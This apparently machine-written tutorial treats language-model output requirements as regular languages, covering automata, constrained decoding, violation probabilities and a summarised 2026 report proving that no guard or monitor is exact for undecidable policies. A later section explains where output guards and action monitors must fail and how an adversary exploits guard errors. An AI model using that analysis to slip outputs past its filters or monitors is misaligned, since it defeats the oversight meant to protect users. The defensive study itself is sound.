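# Writing and checking safety requirements for language models as regular languages

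## Regular languages and the output of a language model

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. The idea dates from the 1950s and underlies the search patterns called regular expressions. It is useful for language models because some requirements on their output concern only the form of the text, so a reply can be checked without interpreting it. For instance, a clinic's assistant may have to put OK or REFER alone on its first line, never print a patient number, and keep to 280 characters. When such a requirement is a regular language, a short program can check whether any finished reply meets it, and will give the same answer every time.

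A precise description of the allowed outputs is a specification. Here a specification is always a set of strings.

### Strings, regular expressions and automata

An alphabet is a finite, nonempty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and the string of length zero is called the empty string, written ε. A language is any set of strings over the alphabet. Spaces and line breaks are symbols like any others. Esparza and Blondin (2023), in *Automata Theory*, give the example of *Hamlet*, which is a single string of about 186,400 symbols over an alphabet of 67. A model's three-paragraph reply is likewise one string, and a specification for replies is a language.

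Many useful languages are infinite, so we can't list all their members. Regular expressions describe some of these languages in a finite notation. The smallest expressions stand for the empty set, ε, or a single symbol, and three operations build larger ones: concatenation (one part after another), alternatives (written `|`), and repetition (written `*`, meaning any number of copies, including none). For example, `(ab)*c` describes c, abc, ababc and so on, while `a*|b*` describes aa and bbbb but not ab. A language is regular if some regular expression describes it. Programming libraries extend regular expressions with other features, such as requiring a later part of a string to repeat an earlier part, and some of these can describe languages that aren't regular. Below, "regular expression" has only the mathematical sense.

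Where a regular expression is a recipe for producing strings, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a procedure for testing them. It consists of

- a finite set of states,
- an alphabet,
- a start state,
- a set of accepting states, and
- a transition function, which fixes exactly one next state for every pair of state and symbol.

The automaton begins in the start state and reads the string one symbol at a time, moving to the next state given by the transition function. It accepts the string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and otherwise rejects it.

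Take the alphabet {a, b} and the requirement that bb never occur. Three states are enough:

| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | clear | one-b | yes |
| one-b | clear | broken | yes |
| broken | broken | broken | no |

On the string abab, the automaton starts in clear, moves through clear, one-b, clear and one-b, and accepts because one-b is an accepting state. On abba, it starts in clear, moves through clear, one-b, broken and broken, and rejects. It stays in broken on the final a because no transition leads out of that state. Esparza and Blondin call such a state a trap state.

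As it reads a string, a DFA stores only its current state, so it needs no more memory for a million symbols than for four. It therefore cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, no DFA recognises the set of strings with equally many a's and b's.

The expression `(a|ba)*(b|ε)` describes the same language as the table. Regular expressions and DFAs can describe exactly the same languages, and algorithms can convert either form into the other.

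### Combining and comparing specifications

Regular languages are closed under union, intersection and complement, so applying these operations to regular languages gives a regular language. Each operation has an algorithm that takes DFAs and returns a DFA for the result.

Complement is useful because people find it easier to describe what is forbidden than everything that is allowed. Esparza and Blondin give the example of strings over {a, b} that do not contain aba. That description is easy to understand, but the regular expression written directly for it is `(b|aa*bb)*(ε|aa*(b|ε))`. Someone writing a requirement can instead write the pattern "contains aba" and have software compute the complement.

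Intersection combines separate requirements into one specification. The construction runs two DFAs in parallel, and each of its states is a pair of states, one from each DFA, so the sizes can multiply. In the worst case, ten requirements with ten states each could need ten billion states. Esparza and Blondin give examples where a pair of automata reaches the worst case, though the construction often produces more states than the result needs.

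Algorithms can also always answer two questions about finished specifications. The first, emptiness, is whether a language contains no strings. A DFA's language is empty exactly when no accepting state is reachable from the start state. If the intersection of two requirements is empty, no output can satisfy both. The second, inclusion, is whether every string of one language belongs to another. An inclusion test can check, for example, whether a new, stricter specification forbids everything that the old one did. The first language is included in the second exactly when its intersection with the complement of the second is empty.

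When inclusion fails, the algorithm can also produce a string that shows the failure. In an example from Esparza and Blondin, one automaton accepts exactly the multiples of 3 in binary notation, and the algorithm checks whether a second automaton accepts them all. The second automaton accepts every multiple from 0 to 27, so testing the first ten would reveal no error. The inclusion check finds that it rejects 11110, which is 30. Testing one more multiple would also have found this error, but if the second automaton did accept every multiple, no number of tests could have proved it.

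### How a language model produces a string

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Patterns are normally defined over characters, so applying them to tokens takes some care, but the probabilities are simplest to state over tokens.

Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper on computing how likely a model is to satisfy a requirement, describe the standard loop. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when it draws a special end token. The probability of a complete response t₁ t₂ … tₙ is therefore a product:

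P(t₁ … tₙ end | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(end | prompt, t₁ … tₙ)

The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) give an example in which a model starts with "The" with probability 0.04, continues with "best" with probability 0.13, and then stops with probability 0.22. The complete output "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Leaving out the last factor gives 0.0052, the probability that the output begins with "The best", whatever follows. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) calls this the prefix probability. The difference matters for requirements that forbid a beginning, because an output that starts that way violates the requirement however it continues.

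The product formula does not guarantee that the loop ends. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a toy model that, after each a, writes another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes b forever. Its output is finite with probability 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), or one third, and never ends with probability two thirds. In practice, operators cap the number of tokens, so some replies are cut off.

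The distribution from which the program draws is often not the one that the model first computed. Three common settings alter it:

- **Temperature** raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values of T below 1 favour the likely tokens, and values above 1 favour the unlikely ones.
- **Top-k** keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. With k = 1 the program always takes the likeliest token, which practitioners call greedy decoding.
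- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose that a language model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the third would break the specification. The model breaks it 10 per cent of the time under plain sampling, about 19 per cent at temperature 2, about 2 per cent at temperature 0.5, and never under top-k sampling with k = 2. The violation probability, meaning the probability that an output breaks the specification, therefore depends on the decoding setting as well as the model and the prompt, and a figure reported without the setting is not very informative.

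Without a cut-off, a language model rarely gives any token a probability of zero. Models typically turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, as *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes. Under plain sampling, a model can therefore emit almost any string, as Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2023) point out in *Validating Large Language Models with RELM*. There is then little point in asking whether a model could print a forbidden string, and it is more useful to ask how likely it is to do so.

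### Requirements that fail early and requirements that wait for the end

A requirement is prefix-closed if, whenever an output meets it, every prefix of that output meets it too. "Never contains bb" and any maximum length are examples. Once an output breaks such a requirement, no continuation can repair it, so a checker can stop reading at the first breach. In a DFA, the breach leads to a rejecting state with no path back to an accepting one, like the state "broken" above.

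In formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, such requirements are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety", and a maximum length is a safety property even if nobody's safety depends on it.

A checker can't enforce "must contain a warning" by rejecting every beginning that lacks one, because all replies start without their warning. It has to wait for the warning or the end token. Esparza and Blondin treat the corresponding class for programs that run forever, liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens and which only an infinite run can violate. A model's reply is easier to check because it ends or the operator cuts it off, and an ordinary DFA can then determine whether it contains the warning. A reply cut off at the token cap may fail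 this requirement even though a few more tokens would have met it.

Suresh and colleagues hold that most requirements relevant to deployment are naturally prefix-closed, including the privacy, insecure-code and toxicity requirements they test. That seems right for prohibitions. But the empty reply satisfies every prefix-closed requirement that any reply can satisfy, so a model that writes nothing will meet a specification made only of prohibitions. If the model needs to do something, the specification must also include an obligation.

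An obligation can fail before the output ends if there is a length limit. Suppose a reply may have at most 20 characters and must contain the word WARNING. If the reply reaches 14 characters without having begun the word, it can no longer meet the requirement, because only six characters remain for seven letters. Suresh and colleagues use this idea to include obligations in their method. They accept every beginning that could still grow into a satisfying output, and make the final check when the output is complete. The set of these beginnings is always prefix-closed, even when the requirement is not.

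### One specification, three uses

The same DFA can be used to judge an output, measure a model, or constrain generation. Pairing the "no bb" automaton with a toy model shows how these uses differ. At every step, the model writes a with probability 0.5, writes b with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.2.

Judging means checking one existing output. The checker runs the DFA over the output, in time proportional to its length, and reports whether it passes. For example, abab passes and abba fails. The checker doesn't need access to the model, and its result doesn't show what the model would write next time.

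Measuring concerns the model. The violation probability is the total probability of all complete outputs that the DFA rejects. For the toy model two equations give it exactly. Let v be the chance of an eventual breach from the state clear, and w the chance from one-b:

v = 0.5v + 0.3w

w = 0.5v + 0.3

The solution is w = 3/7 and v = 9/35, so about 26 per cent of outputs contain bb. The calculation is short only because the toy model's probabilities never change. A real model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Suresh and colleagues therefore call exact computation infeasible and compute upper and lower bounds instead.

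In constrained decoding, the decoding program looks up the DFA's current state at each step, gives probability zero to every token that could not lead to an allowed output, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) points out that the set of permitted tokens depends only on the current state, so the program doesn't need to look back over the earlier text. In the state one-b, the toy model can no longer write b, and the probabilities of writing a and stopping become 5/7 and 2/7. As a result, no output contains bb. The underlying model is unchanged, however, and still breaks the rule 26 per cent of the time when run without the constraint. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe measurement and constrained decoding as complementary.

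In all three uses, a pass means only that the string conforms to the written pattern. A specification that forbids a particular string will pass an output that spells it with a space in the middle. An output can also have the correct layout and still have the wrong content. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) forced two small models from 2024 to answer grade-school mathematics problems in a fixed layout, with one field for the reasoning and one for the final answer. A wrong number in the answer field fits this layout as well as the right one does. Gemma2-9B gave the right answer 84.2 per cent of the time and LLaMA3-8B 48.9 per cent, though newer models would surely score higher.

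## Deciding whether a requirement is regular

A program that reads a reply once, from left to right, has to store something about the part it has already read. Suppose it can always make do with one note from a fixed list, however long the reply becomes. Each note can then serve as a state of a finite automaton, and the requirement is regular. If the list has to grow with the reply, the requirement isn't regular. This suggests a procedure for sorting requirements:

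1. Settle which strings pass. If two people who have only the reply in front of them could disagree, the requirement doesn't yet describe a set of strings. "The advice is medically sound" stops here until someone decides which replies count as sound. If they would also need the prompt, take each prompt separately.
2. List the notes that a checker would need. If the list is finite, the requirement is regular, and it needs at most that many states.
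3. If the list seems endless, look for infinitely many beginnings of replies that all need different continuations. Finding them proves that the requirement isn't regular.
4. Ask whether a limit on length, depth or number would serve the purpose just as well, and count the states that it would cost.
5. If no limit is acceptable, ask whether an algorithm of any kind can check the requirement.

### Requirements that a finite automaton can check

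To forbid a known eight-letter password, a checker needs to track only how many of the password's first letters the text currently ends with. Nine states are enough, one for each count from 0 to 7 and one for "broken". After a mismatch, the count doesn't always fall to zero. *Fast Searching in Packed Strings* (2009) uses the pattern ababca as an example. If the text so far is ababa, the fifth letter ends a match of four, but the last three letters, aba, also begin the pattern, so the count drops only to three. This machine, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt automaton, has one state for each beginning of the pattern, including the empty one. According to *Minimization of Automata* (2010), n + 1 states is also the minimum for recognising strings that end in a given word of n letters. Forbidding the word takes the same number, but the last state becomes a trap, which the machine never leaves.

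A poor choice of what the checker remembers adds unnecessary states. To recognize strings over {a, b} that contain aaa, a checker could track either the last two letters or the length of the current run of a's. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) finds that tracking the run takes fewer states, and that no smaller automaton recognizes this language.

For a list of forbidden words, the Aho–Corasick construction makes one state for each distinct prefix of the listed words, in time proportional to the list's total length. The resulting automaton may be larger than necessary. *Minimization of Automata* gives the example of forbidding ab and bb over the alphabet {a, b}. These words have five distinct prefixes, but forbidding them is the same as forbidding any b after the first character, which can be done with three states.

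Patterns are regular too, though the number of states they need varies more. The clinic's patient numbers, PT- and six digits, have nine characters and need ten states, because the checker doesn't have to remember which digits it has read. For other patterns, it must track several overlapping partial matches at once. *Quotient complexity of ideal languages* (2009) proves a limit for patterns that have no match inside a longer match. If the smallest automaton for such a pattern has n states, recognising strings that contain the pattern takes at most 2ⁿ⁻³ + 1 states, and some patterns need that many. For n = 13 the limit is 1,025.

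A maximum length of n characters takes n + 2 states, one for each length from 0 to n and one for "too long". The clinic's limit of 280 therefore takes 282 states.

Any finite list of answers is regular, since a checker can store everything it has read until the text can no longer match any answer on the list. The clinic's rule that OK or REFER must fill the first line takes nine states: the empty text, O, R, RE, REF, REFE, a complete word, anything past the first line, and "broken". The intersection of the clinic's three rules is also regular and takes at most 9 × 10 × 282 = 25,380 states before any merging.

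A finite automaton can check an order rule of the form "B only after A" with just three states. For example, if each action in an agent's log is a symbol and "send" may appear only after "approve", the states are "no approval yet", "approval given" and "rule broken".

A fixed layout, such as a date, then one of three severity words, then free text, is regular because it concatenates regular fields. A DFA needs far more states when a rule counts characters from the end instead of the start. If the twentieth character from the start must be a line break, 22 states are enough. If it must be the twentieth character from the end, the checker has to store whether each of the last 20 characters was a line break, because the reply could stop at any point. That makes 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. The University of Illinois' *Proving Non-regularity* (2024), a set of lecture slides, proves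 that any DFA for such a rule needs at least 2ᵏ states, where k is the distance from the end. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts if any path does, needs only k + 1.

Brackets nested to a fixed depth are regular because a checker has to store only the current depth, which has finitely many possible values. Without the limit, there are infinitely many possible depths, so the requirement is no longer regular.

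### The Myhill–Nerode test

The third step of the procedure needs a proof, because a list of notes that seems endless might be finite with a better choice of notes. Let x and y be two beginnings of a reply. They are distinguishable if there is a continuation z for which one of xz and yz is an allowed output and the other is forbidden.

*Notes on State Minimization* (Trevisan, 2015) gives the argument behind the test. Two beginnings x and y are distinguishable if, for some ending z, exactly one of xz and yz is in the language. If a DFA were in the same state after x as after y, it would also be in the same state after xz as after yz, so it would accept both or reject both and be wrong about one of them. Distinguishable beginnings therefore need different states. If k beginnings are all distinguishable from one another, every DFA for the language has at least k states. If there are infinitely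 many such beginnings, no DFA for the language exists.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from 1957, adds the converse. Two beginnings belong to the same group if no continuation distinguishes them. If the number of groups is finite, the language is regular, and its smallest DFA has exactly one state for each group. The proof constructs this DFA. The character a leads from the group of x to the group of xa, and a group is accepting if its members are allowed outputs. The requirement that bb never occur has three groups (no b at the end, one b at the end, and bb already present), so its three-state DFA can't be made smaller. Textbooks often use the pumping lemma instead, but the University of Illinois slides describe it as less general.

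In practice, the main task is choosing the beginnings. The slides from the University of Illinois call a set of mutually distinguishable strings a fooling set, and advise that all of them, except perhaps one, should be beginnings of allowed outputs. This is because two beginnings that can't be continued into an allowed output behave alike under every continuation, so they can't both be in the set.

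**Nested brackets.** The beginnings `(`, `((`, `(((` and so on each need a different number of closing brackets. There are infinitely many such beginnings, so balanced brackets of unlimited depth are not regular.

**Exact copying.** A requirement might say that a reply must consist of some string written twice, such as abcabc. Such a reply can begin with ab, aab, aaab and so on. Adding aab to the beginning aab gives a valid reply, but adding it to any other beginning on this list doesn't, because both halves would need the same number of a's followed by one b. The same reasoning applies to every beginning on the list, and the list is infinite, so copying isn't regular either.

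**Approvals that accumulate.** The rule "send only after approve" took three states. A similar-sounding rule, in which each "send" uses up one earlier approval and approvals can accumulate, isn't regular. It allows five sends after five approvals but not after four, so an automaton would have to track the number of unused approvals, which has no limit.

A rule that the first line must state a number and that many items must follow isn't regular. The beginnings "1", "2", "3" and so on, each with its line break, all need different continuations, and there are infinitely many of them. Capping the list at 20 items would make the rule regular.

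Closure properties sometimes let us show that a language is not regular by relating it to a simpler one. For example, the set of strings with equally many a's and b's is not regular. If it were, its intersection with the regular language `a*b*` would be regular too. But that intersection is the set of strings with a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, which is not regular for the same reason as the brackets.

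### What a bound costs

With one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of d, there are d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and one for "broken". A maximum depth of ten gives 12 states.

With several kinds of bracket, a checker has to store which kinds are open and in what order, because `([` must be closed by `])` and `[(` by `)]`. For k kinds, there are kⁱ possible sequences of i open brackets. Two kinds nested up to ten deep take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 states, plus one for broken strings, for a total of 2,048. Three kinds take 88,574. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) gives the growth as O(kᵐ⁺¹) states for k kinds and depth m.

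A stack is a store from which only the most recently added item can be removed, which makes it the natural device for matching brackets. A stack with a maximum height has finitely many possible contents, so a finite automaton can represent each as a state. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) proves the corresponding result for language models, that automata with a bounded stack define exactly the same probability distributions over strings as probabilistic finite automata. A finite automaton can therefore always handle nested structure of bounded depth, though it may need a very large number of states.

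Checking copying takes many more states than checking nesting. Suppose a reply must consist of eight arbitrary lowercase letters written twice. After the first eight letters, every possible string needs a different continuation, so by the Myhill–Nerode test a DFA needs at least 26⁸ states, about 2.1 × 10¹¹. Forbidding one known eight-letter password takes only nine states, because the password is known when someone builds the automaton, while the string to be copied is known only once the reply has begun.

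Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, apply the same counting argument to language models whose memory has a fixed size. Such a model's answer depends only on its state at the end of the prompt, so a model with S states can copy at most S different strings correctly. On random strings of length L over D symbols, its error rate is at least 1 − S/Dᴸ. A model with a billion states would fail on more than 99.5 per cent of random eight-letter strings over a 26-letter alphabet.

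Checking a requirement that has many states doesn't always take much memory. An ordinary program can check the eight-letter copy by storing eight letters, which takes about 38 bits. Svete and colleagues describe the same compression in recurrent neural networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one symbol to the next. For b kinds of bracket nested to depth n, the number of states in a finite automaton grows as bⁿ, but a recurrent network can recognise the same strings with a number of neurons proportional to n log b. A large number of states is still a problem for methods that write out every state in advance, including the standard algorithms for minimising and comparing automata.

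Calling a requirement regular is less informative when replies have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many possible replies and every finite set of strings is regular. Every requirement on the clinic's 280-character replies is therefore regular, provided that it picks out a definite set. But there are more than 10⁵⁵³ such replies over the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, so an automaton that lists the acceptable ones is impractical. For bounded output, the practical question is whether someone can write down an automaton of manageable size. A rule that isn't regular without the bound often needs a very large automaton with it.

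### Rules that relate the reply to the prompt

Suppose the clinic lets its assistant repeat the patient number that appears in the prompt, but no other. For any single prompt, this requirement is regular because it forbids a known pattern with one known exception. A single automaton for all prompts would have to read the prompt and then the reply, and it would have to begin the reply in a different state for each of the million possible numbers.

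If the reply must repeat the whole prompt exactly, and prompts can have any length, no single automaton can check this for every prompt, for the same reason that copying isn't regular. For one fixed prompt, though, only one reply is allowed, and an automaton for a prompt of n characters needs just n + 2 states. Requiring the reply to be no longer than the prompt is also regular for each fixed prompt, where it's an ordinary length limit, but not for all prompts together.

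The remedy is to build a new automaton or grammar for each prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) calls such grammars input-dependent. In one of its tasks, the model must decide which entity a name in the text refers to. It chooses from a list of candidates, usually a few dozen, and each text has its own list.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) uses the method for exact copying. The task is to mark passages in a text, such as the names of people. The model has to reproduce the text with tags around each passage, so that removing the tags gives back the original, character for character. No fixed grammar can require this, so the paper combines a small finite-state machine with a cursor that stores the current position in the input. The cursor has finitely many positions for a given text, so the combination is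 a finite automaton whose size depends on the text. Across six datasets and six open-weight models, copying failed in about 56 of 255,312 constrained generations (0.022 per cent). In every failure, a reasoning model had run out of tokens or had never finished its reasoning.

In such a system, the specification is a program that takes a prompt and returns an automaton. Emptiness and inclusion tests still work on each automaton, but a result for one prompt may not hold for another. The program that builds the automata therefore also needs testing.

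### Beyond regular languages

Requirements that no finite automaton can check still differ greatly in difficulty. The next class up from the regular languages is the context-free languages, which an automaton with an unlimited stack can recognise. To check that brackets balance, the automaton puts each opening bracket on the stack and takes it off when the matching closing bracket arrives. Balanced brackets are therefore context-free, however deeply they nest and however many kinds there are.

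The language of strings written twice is not context-free, and Štulc and Drchal cite it as a textbook example. A stack returns its contents in reverse order, so a machine with one stack can check whether the second half of a string mirrors the first, but not whether it repeats the first.

Context-free specifications also lack some of the properties that make regular ones convenient. The intersection of two context-free languages need not be context-free, and no general algorithm can test whether one includes the other. If a limit on nesting depth does no harm, it's usually worth accepting to keep the requirement regular.

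An ordinary program can still check copying easily by cutting the string in half and comparing the halves. A language is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly reports whether a given string belongs to it. All regular and context-free languages are decidable, and so is nearly any rule about form that a person would think to write.

A language is undecidable if no algorithm can determine, for every string, whether it belongs to the language. The University of Illinois slides show that some languages have no DFA. Every DFA has a finite description, so we can number the DFAs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many languages to number this way. Programs also have finite descriptions, so the same argument shows that some languages are undecidable. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

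### Guards for decidable and undecidable policies

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use this last boundary to work out when a filter on a language model's output can be perfect. Their technical report from November 2026 defines three things:

- A **generator** is a computable function that takes a prompt and a random seed and returns a finite output. It is full if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.
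- A **policy** is the set of forbidden outputs, and so the complement of a specification.
- A **guard** is a computable function that takes a prompt and an output, and either blocks the output or passes it. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the generator can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

Theorem 1 of the report states that, for a full generator, an exact guard (one that is both sound and permissive) exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

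One direction of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on each output and ignore the prompt.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. Then the following algorithm decides the policy, meaning that it determines whether any given string w is forbidden. It runs the generator on every combination of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until one produces w. This search always ends because the generator is full. The algorithm then gives the guard w and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact. The search is necessary because the guard's guarantee covers only outputs that the generator can produce on the given prompt.

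If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many errors, the guard plus a table of corrections would decide the policy. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them. Likewise, a permissive guard must pass infinitely many forbidden outputs.

The proof applies to any guard that is a computable function, including a second language model acting as judge. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, any randomised guard that always halts will give the wrong verdict on some output with probability at least one half. As they acknowledge, these results follow from classical theorems, and several are close to earlier ones. They add a precise condition on the policy, which shows when it's pointless to look for a better filter.

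#### Phrases, arithmetic and programs

A ban on certain phrasings is a regular requirement if the phrasings form a regular language. The strings that contain one of them then also form a regular language, so an exact guard exists. The guard can take some account of context, for example by forbidding a word unless a certain other word immediately follows it.

No algorithm can decide whether a sentence complies with a policy that forbids every false sentence about whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and forbids no true one. Such an algorithm could be used to list all the true sentences and only those, which no machine can do, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. This result depends on the policy covering both operations, because truth is decidable for sentences that use addition but not multiplication.

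The behaviour of programs matters most in practice, since many models now write code that other systems run. A behavioural policy permits or forbids a program based only on the actions it performs, so two programs that perform the same actions on every input are treated the same way. Amer and colleagues adapt Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs compute, to show that every such policy is undecidable unless it forbids all programs or none.

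If a policy forbids programs that delete a file, no guard can always judge correctly from a program's text whether it complies. For any program e, it's easy to write another program that runs e without performing any of its actions and then deletes a file if e stops. The new program deletes a file exactly when e stops, so a guard that could always judge it correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

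Someone can confirm that a program is harmful by running it until it deletes a file, but no procedure can list exactly the harmless ones. If every program is guaranteed to stop within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, a guard can decide whether a program is harmful by running it to the end. A guard can also decide whether any program deletes a file within a million steps.

Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but only for an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this extension is not a theorem about persuasion.

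#### Watching actions instead of reading programs

A guard has to evaluate a program before it runs, while a monitor observes the program's actions one at a time and can stop it before the next one. If the violation is itself an action, such as a call that deletes a file, an exact monitor exists. It stops the program whenever the next action is on the forbidden list. It doesn't need to predict anything, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The allowed sequences of actions form a prefix-closed regular language, and its automaton has two states.

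This is a good reason to control an agent where its actions take effect, but the guarantee holds only if someone specifies the harmful actions as a set of symbols and the monitor can see and stop every action. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm is in what they write. If the violation is delivering a string that an undecidable policy forbids, the monitor has to make the same decision as a guard, so no exact monitor exists.

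#### Bounded outputs and average error

Theorem 1 assumes that the generator can produce every finite string. A model under plain sampling comes close, but any cap on the number of tokens breaks the assumption. With a cap, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, hence decidable and even regular, and an exact guard exists. (The theorem's negative half also holds for some generators that aren't full, as long as they can produce every string that the reduction from the halting problem needs, but a cap rules that out as well.)

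An exact guard exists for every maximum length, but Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a maximum length and return that guard. If one could, we could decide whether any string is forbidden by building the guard for that string's length and running it. For a deployed system with a token cap, the result therefore rules out a general method of building perfect guards. It doesn't show that a particular system has no perfect guard, or that its guard would need a lot of computation.

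The theorem is also about how many strings a guard gets wrong, regardless of how often they occur, and infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings has a total probability arbitrarily close to 1. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks permitted outputs as rarely as required. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for a guard's average error and doesn't show that guardrails fail in ordinary use. For an undecidable policy, though, no single algorithm can produce such a guard from every finite set.

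A low average error rate offers little protection against an adversary, who looks for strings the guard gets wrong. Suppose that one use in a thousand is hostile and that half of those uses get a forbidden output past the guard. If each such output causes harm of at least λ, the expected harm is at least λ/2,000 per use, whatever the error rate on ordinary traffic. This also holds for decidable policies if the guard is imperfect. Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the use over which to measure it and the adversary it assumes.

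Many everyday requirements are hard to check mainly because they don't specify a set of outputs, rather than because the set is undecidable. For example, a clinic that wants no unsound advice hasn't defined which outputs count as unsound. The usual approach is to write a pattern as a stand-in and measure how often it errs.

### Examples by class

The state counts below are for the smallest DFA unless marked otherwise, and they treat characters as symbols except where the rule concerns actions.

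| Requirement | Class | Cost or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never contains a known eight-letter password | Regular | 9 states |
| Never contains PT- and six digits | Regular | 10 states |
| Has at most 280 characters | Regular | 282 states |
| "Send" only after "approve", in a log of actions | Regular | 3 states |
| One kind of bracket, balanced to depth ten at most | Regular | 12 states |
| Eight arbitrary lowercase letters, written twice | Regular | At least 2.1 × 10¹¹ states |
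| Brackets balanced to any depth | Context-free, not regular | Each number of open brackets needs a different continuation |
| Any string, written twice | Decidable, not context-free | A program can compare the halves |
| Repeats the prompt exactly | Regular for each prompt, not for all together | n + 2 states for a prompt of n characters |
| Contains no false sentence of arithmetic | Undecidable | Gödel's first incompleteness theorem |
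| Is a program that never deletes a file | Undecidable from the text | Rice's theorem; a monitor that can stop every deletion is exact |
| Gives medically sound advice | None yet | Nobody has specified the set of strings |

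## Writing the specification and testing it before use

The clinic's three rules are regular, but their English wording leaves several points open. It's unclear whether "OK." with a full stop counts as OK, whether pt-204518 is a patient number, and whether the 280 characters include line breaks. An automaton gives one answer to each of these questions, so the person writing the specification has to choose it. A workable order is:

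1. Fix the alphabet, and decide which differences between characters to ignore.
2. Decide whether each pattern must match the whole reply or only part of it.
3. Write each rule. For a prohibition, write the forbidden pattern and take its complement.
4. Intersect the rules.
5. Test the result.

### Alphabet and normalisation

A DFA needs a next state for every symbol, so the alphabet has to cover everything the model can print. Unicode has about 1.1 million code points, the numbers that stand for characters. The clinic's rules distinguish only 11 groups of them, which the automaton can use as its symbols: the letters O, K, R, E, F, P and T, the hyphen, the digits, the line break, and everything else. If the "everything else" group is missing, an emoji in a reply has no transition, and what happens then depends on the program running the automaton.

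Text that looks the same to a reader can consist of different code points. A patient number with a non-breaking hyphen, or with an invisible zero-width space after PT, doesn't match the pattern of PT- followed by six digits. Unicode defines standard normalisations for such cases. The broadest, NFKC, turns full-width digits into ordinary ones, but it doesn't remove zero-width spaces, change en dashes or letter case, or turn a non-breaking hyphen into an ordinary keyboard hyphen. The clinic would have to list these replacements itself.

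The rule banning patient numbers should ignore case and the kind of dash. The rule for the first line should probably require an exact match, especially if another program reads that line. The length limit depends on the unit used for counting, because é can be one code point or two, and JavaScript's built-in length counts most emoji as two characters.

It is therefore better to build the normalisation into each automaton than to normalise the reply once for all three rules. Let h(a) be the normalised form of the character a. Wherever the original DFA moves from state q to state r on h(a), the new DFA moves from q to r on a. If h deletes a, the new DFA stays in q. This adds no states, and all three automata can then read the same raw text. The method works only if h treats each character independently of its neighbours. Joining an e and a separate accent into é depends on both characters,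 so a program has to do that beforehand.

### Matching the whole reply or searching within it

A regular expression in the mathematical sense describes complete strings, but many library functions search for a match anywhere in the text. In Python, `re.fullmatch` tests the whole string, `re.match` requires only that the match start at the beginning, and `re.search` accepts a match at any position. The reply "This is not OK" therefore passes a check that uses `re.search` with the pattern `OK|REFER`.

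Anchors tie a pattern to the start (`^`) or the end (`$`) of the text, and they are easy to misplace. The pattern `^OK|REFER$` means "starts with OK, or ends with REFER", so it passes "OKAY, ignore the rash". Putting brackets around the alternatives, as in `^(OK|REFER)$`, fixes that, but the new pattern rejects any reply with advice below the first line. In multi-line mode, where the anchors match at the start and end of every line, the same pattern passes a reply whose fourth line is OK.

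For a forbidden pattern, by contrast, the program needs to look for a match anywhere in the reply. If it tests the patient-number pattern against the whole reply, it catches only replies that consist entirely of a patient number. Every other leak is a miss, meaning an unacceptable output that the specification accepts.

A missing boundary can also distort a measurement. Kuchnik and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL which of ten subjects a man or a woman "was trained in". In one setting, most answers were "art", apparently in part because the model was starting longer words such as "artificial".

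Write Σ for any character including the line break, D for a digit and ⏎ for a line break. The clinic's rules are then:

- **First line:** `(OK|REFER)(ε|⏎Σ*)`
- **Patient numbers:** the complement of `Σ*PT-DDDDDDΣ*`
- **Length:** `(Σ|ε)` repeated 280 times, which most libraries abbreviate with `{0,280}`

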